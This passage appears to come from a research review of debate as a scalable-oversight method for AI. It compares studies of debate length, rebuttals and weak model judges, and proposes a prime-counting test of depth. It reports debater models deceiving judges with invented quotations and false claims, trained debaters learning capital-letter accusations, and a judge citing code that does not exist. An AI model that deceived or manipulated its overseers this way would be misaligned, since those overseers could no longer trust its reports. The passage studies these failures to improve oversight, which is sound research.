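Khan and colleagues tested the widest range of lengths. Their GPT-4-Turbo debaters debated 400 reading questions for up to six rounds, and model judges were most accurate after one or two. After that, weaker judges such as GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate, while GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy stayed high. The researchers infer that the debater with the false answer becomes more persuasive in later rounds. They still used three rounds in their main experiments, so that debaters could criticise each other in the second and defend themselves in the third. In consultancy, accuracy rose with more rounds, possibly because the judge could question the consultant.

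In their 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues cut debates from three rounds to one and found no significant effect. In a single round of simultaneous speeches, neither debater can reply to the other, so the comparison tested whether replies help. The researchers call the result a "mildly negative sign" for debate, but suggest that trained models might learn to use later rounds to refute earlier arguments.

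*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* separates the critic's opening from everything said afterwards. In the three pairs of models where debate helped, adding this opening to the bare solution raised the judge's macro-F1 score by 14 to 18.5 points. Elasky and colleagues then compared judges who read only the solution and the opening with judges who also read the later speeches:

| Debaters and judge | Problems | Same verdict with and without later speeches | Change in error rate from adding them, in points |
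|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 120 | 99.2% | −0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 119 | 94.1% | −0.8 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 976 | 96.3% | +0.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 982 | 93.6% | −1.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 988 | 86.6% | −0.2 |

For the Gemini pair, the 0.8-point change comes from a single puzzle. For the weakest pair, the later speeches changed 132 verdicts, 104 of them in the proposer's favour, but the judge made almost as many errors as before. The full debates used roughly twice as many tokens. The researchers limit their conclusion to judging existing answers, because speeches that do not change the verdict might still help in training.

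### Rebuttals under stronger optimization

In the best-of-N experiment, Arcadia Alignment found that a rebuttal raised the accuracy of the selected solutions on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. But on Lean proofs, the rebuttal lowered accuracy and made the judge more likely to accept the proposer's solution.

To check whether the gains came merely from generating more text, the team also let the proposer think, without a critic, for as many tokens as the longest debates used. Debate still did better on the programming problems and puzzles, but the extra thinking did better on the proofs. A further benefit would have been hard to measure with only 28 questions and with accuracy already close to its ceiling on the programming problems and puzzles.

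Kenton and colleagues compared debates of different lengths in their 2026 experiment, which trained the debaters. They weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could rarely solve the problems itself. Throughout training, this judge's verdicts stayed most reliable when it read a solution, critique and rebuttal, and least reliable when it read only a solution. Alice's accuracy on new problems followed the same order. With a rebuttal, it nearly matched the accuracy achieved with the standard judge and a critique but no rebuttal. In preliminary runs with the standard judge, adding a rebuttal gave no advantage.

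This is the best evidence that a third message can help, but the transcripts suggest that it may have helped mainly by making Bob's bluffs less effective, which is not the reason the theorem gives. Against the weakened judge, Bob often invented quotations or falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem. Alice's rebuttals used capital letters and accusations, but the judge focused more on the mathematics when it read them.

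*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) had people answer questions, assess answers, or assess other people's critiques of answers. On mathematics questions from China's university entrance exam, their accuracy was 66.3%, 82.5% and 90.6% respectively. Part of the rise comes from the extra work behind each later judgment. When the researchers used majority votes to make the effort comparable, the figures were 81.8%, 86.6% and 90.6%. The result suggests that judging a critique can be easier than judging an answer, but this was not a contest, and nobody was rewarded for misleading the next person.

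### Why extra rounds may not help

The tasks may not need longer debates. A problem can be very hard to solve and still take only a short debate to settle. If a program is wrong, a critic can name an input on which it fails, and two messages are enough if the judge can work out the correct output. A complete Lean proof needs only one message, because a computer can check it. In the reading experiments, a single quotation may decide the question. The theorem gives no reason to expect a third message to help on such tasks, so if it does help, it probably does so by correcting the judge's mistakes.

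The judge may also be able to check a critique without a reply. In one of Elasky and colleagues' programming problems, a program had to build a tree whose branches added up to a requested total. The critic argued that the program accepted totals too small for any tree. The judge worked out the minimum and confirmed the error with a three-node example that neither debater had used. When the researchers replaced this judge with a stronger model, the benefit of the critic's opening fell from 18.5 points to 4.6. Kenton and colleagues' results fit the same explanation, since the rebuttal helped only the weakened judge.

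But a weak judge may fail to use the extra rounds. In another problem, the critic pointed out in its last speech that a program gave the wrong answer when the input was zero. The gpt-oss-20B judge replied that the program handled zero as a special case, although the code contained no such case, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

Debaters also waste turns by repeating themselves. One critic skipped a step when tracing a correct program and rejected it. The proposer pointed out the missing step, but the critic repeated the same trace. On a visual puzzle, a critic misread a 6 as a 7 and kept insisting on the 7 after the proposer quoted the row again. Training might reduce this repetition, since a debater who ignores a good reply should lose more often. However, Alice's capital letters and accusations show that training can also teach debaters to misuse extra turns.

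These debates do not have to narrow the way the prime-counting debate does, and this is the difference that matters most for the theorem. Arcadia Alignment's critics could raise up to three flaws, its proposers had to answer all of them, and the judge then assessed the whole solution. Kenton and colleagues point out that finding a flaw in Alice's reasoning did not settle the verdict in their 2026 experiment, because a flawed solution can still end with the right answer. The judge may have to solve the problem anyway, so much of the benefit of locating a single error is lost. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' prover-estimator game does narrow to one subclaim at a time, but the evidence that its extra levels help is theoretical.

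### What a null result can tell us

The theorem guarantees a correct answer after enough rounds, but not that each round will improve the answer. On a task that needs many rounds, the first few may add almost nothing.

Suppose Alice writes a hidden list of the primes among about a million numbers (2^20) and includes one number that is not prime. Bob knows which one, and the judge can check only a single number. If the debate halves the disputed range three times, 131,072 numbers remain. If it stops there and the judge checks one at random, the chance of finding the error is 1 in 131,072. After 19 halvings the chance is one in two, and after 20 the judge is certain to find the error.

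An experiment that compared one round with three on this task would show no measurable benefit from the extra rounds, even though the full debate works perfectly. It would also show none on a task that one critique can settle. The null results above are therefore compatible with the theorem, but they do not support it, because they would look the same if longer debates never helped. They do count against the practical hope that giving today's models more turns will make weak judges more accurate.

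### A test of depth

A better test would use a task that needs a known number of rounds. Counting the primes in a range is suitable because each doubling of the range adds one halving. The judge should be able to add two numbers and check whether a single number is prime, but not count the primes in the whole range. Alice's list would be correct in half the debates and contain one false prime in the rest. The experimenters would vary the size of the range and the number of halvings allowed.

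If Bob always chose the false half and the judge accepted Alice's total unless it found an error, the judge's accuracy would be:

| Numbers in the range | 2 halvings | 4 halvings | 8 halvings | 12 halvings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 62.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 256 | 50.8% | 53.1% | 100% | 100% |
| 4,096 | 50.0% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 100% |

The experiment becomes informative when trained models play both sides and a person or a language model judges, since scripted debaters and a computer program as the judge would only confirm the arithmetic. For example, if Bob chose the false half nine times in ten, he would expose a false list 66% of the time over four halvings, but only 28% over 12. Researchers could record every choice to tell whether accuracy fell because Bob lost track of the error or because the judge made a mistake at the end. They would also need to check that Bob cannot defeat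 a correct list, and compare the results with ordinary debates of the same length, in case the extra text caused any improvement.

The same test would work with a deterministic simulation that had no shortcut to its final state. None of the experiments described here includes such a test. Irving and colleagues set out both procedures in 2018 but tested only the digit game. Guan and Hou came closest, with debaters who repeatedly split claims about a story until a stronger model checked the last one. But the protocols they compared had the same depth limit, so they did not compare depths. A question about a story also has no known number of steps, and their prover barely learned.

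Arcadia Alignment wants to study games that reward splitting a problem into simpler claims, but its best-of-N method becomes expensive as debates get longer. It generated 50,000 rebuttals per question, and adding 20 replies to each would take another million model calls, or roughly $10,000 per question at the same price per call. A prime-counting game would avoid much of this cost because the correct choice at each halving is known, so researchers can score a single path without searching the whole tree.
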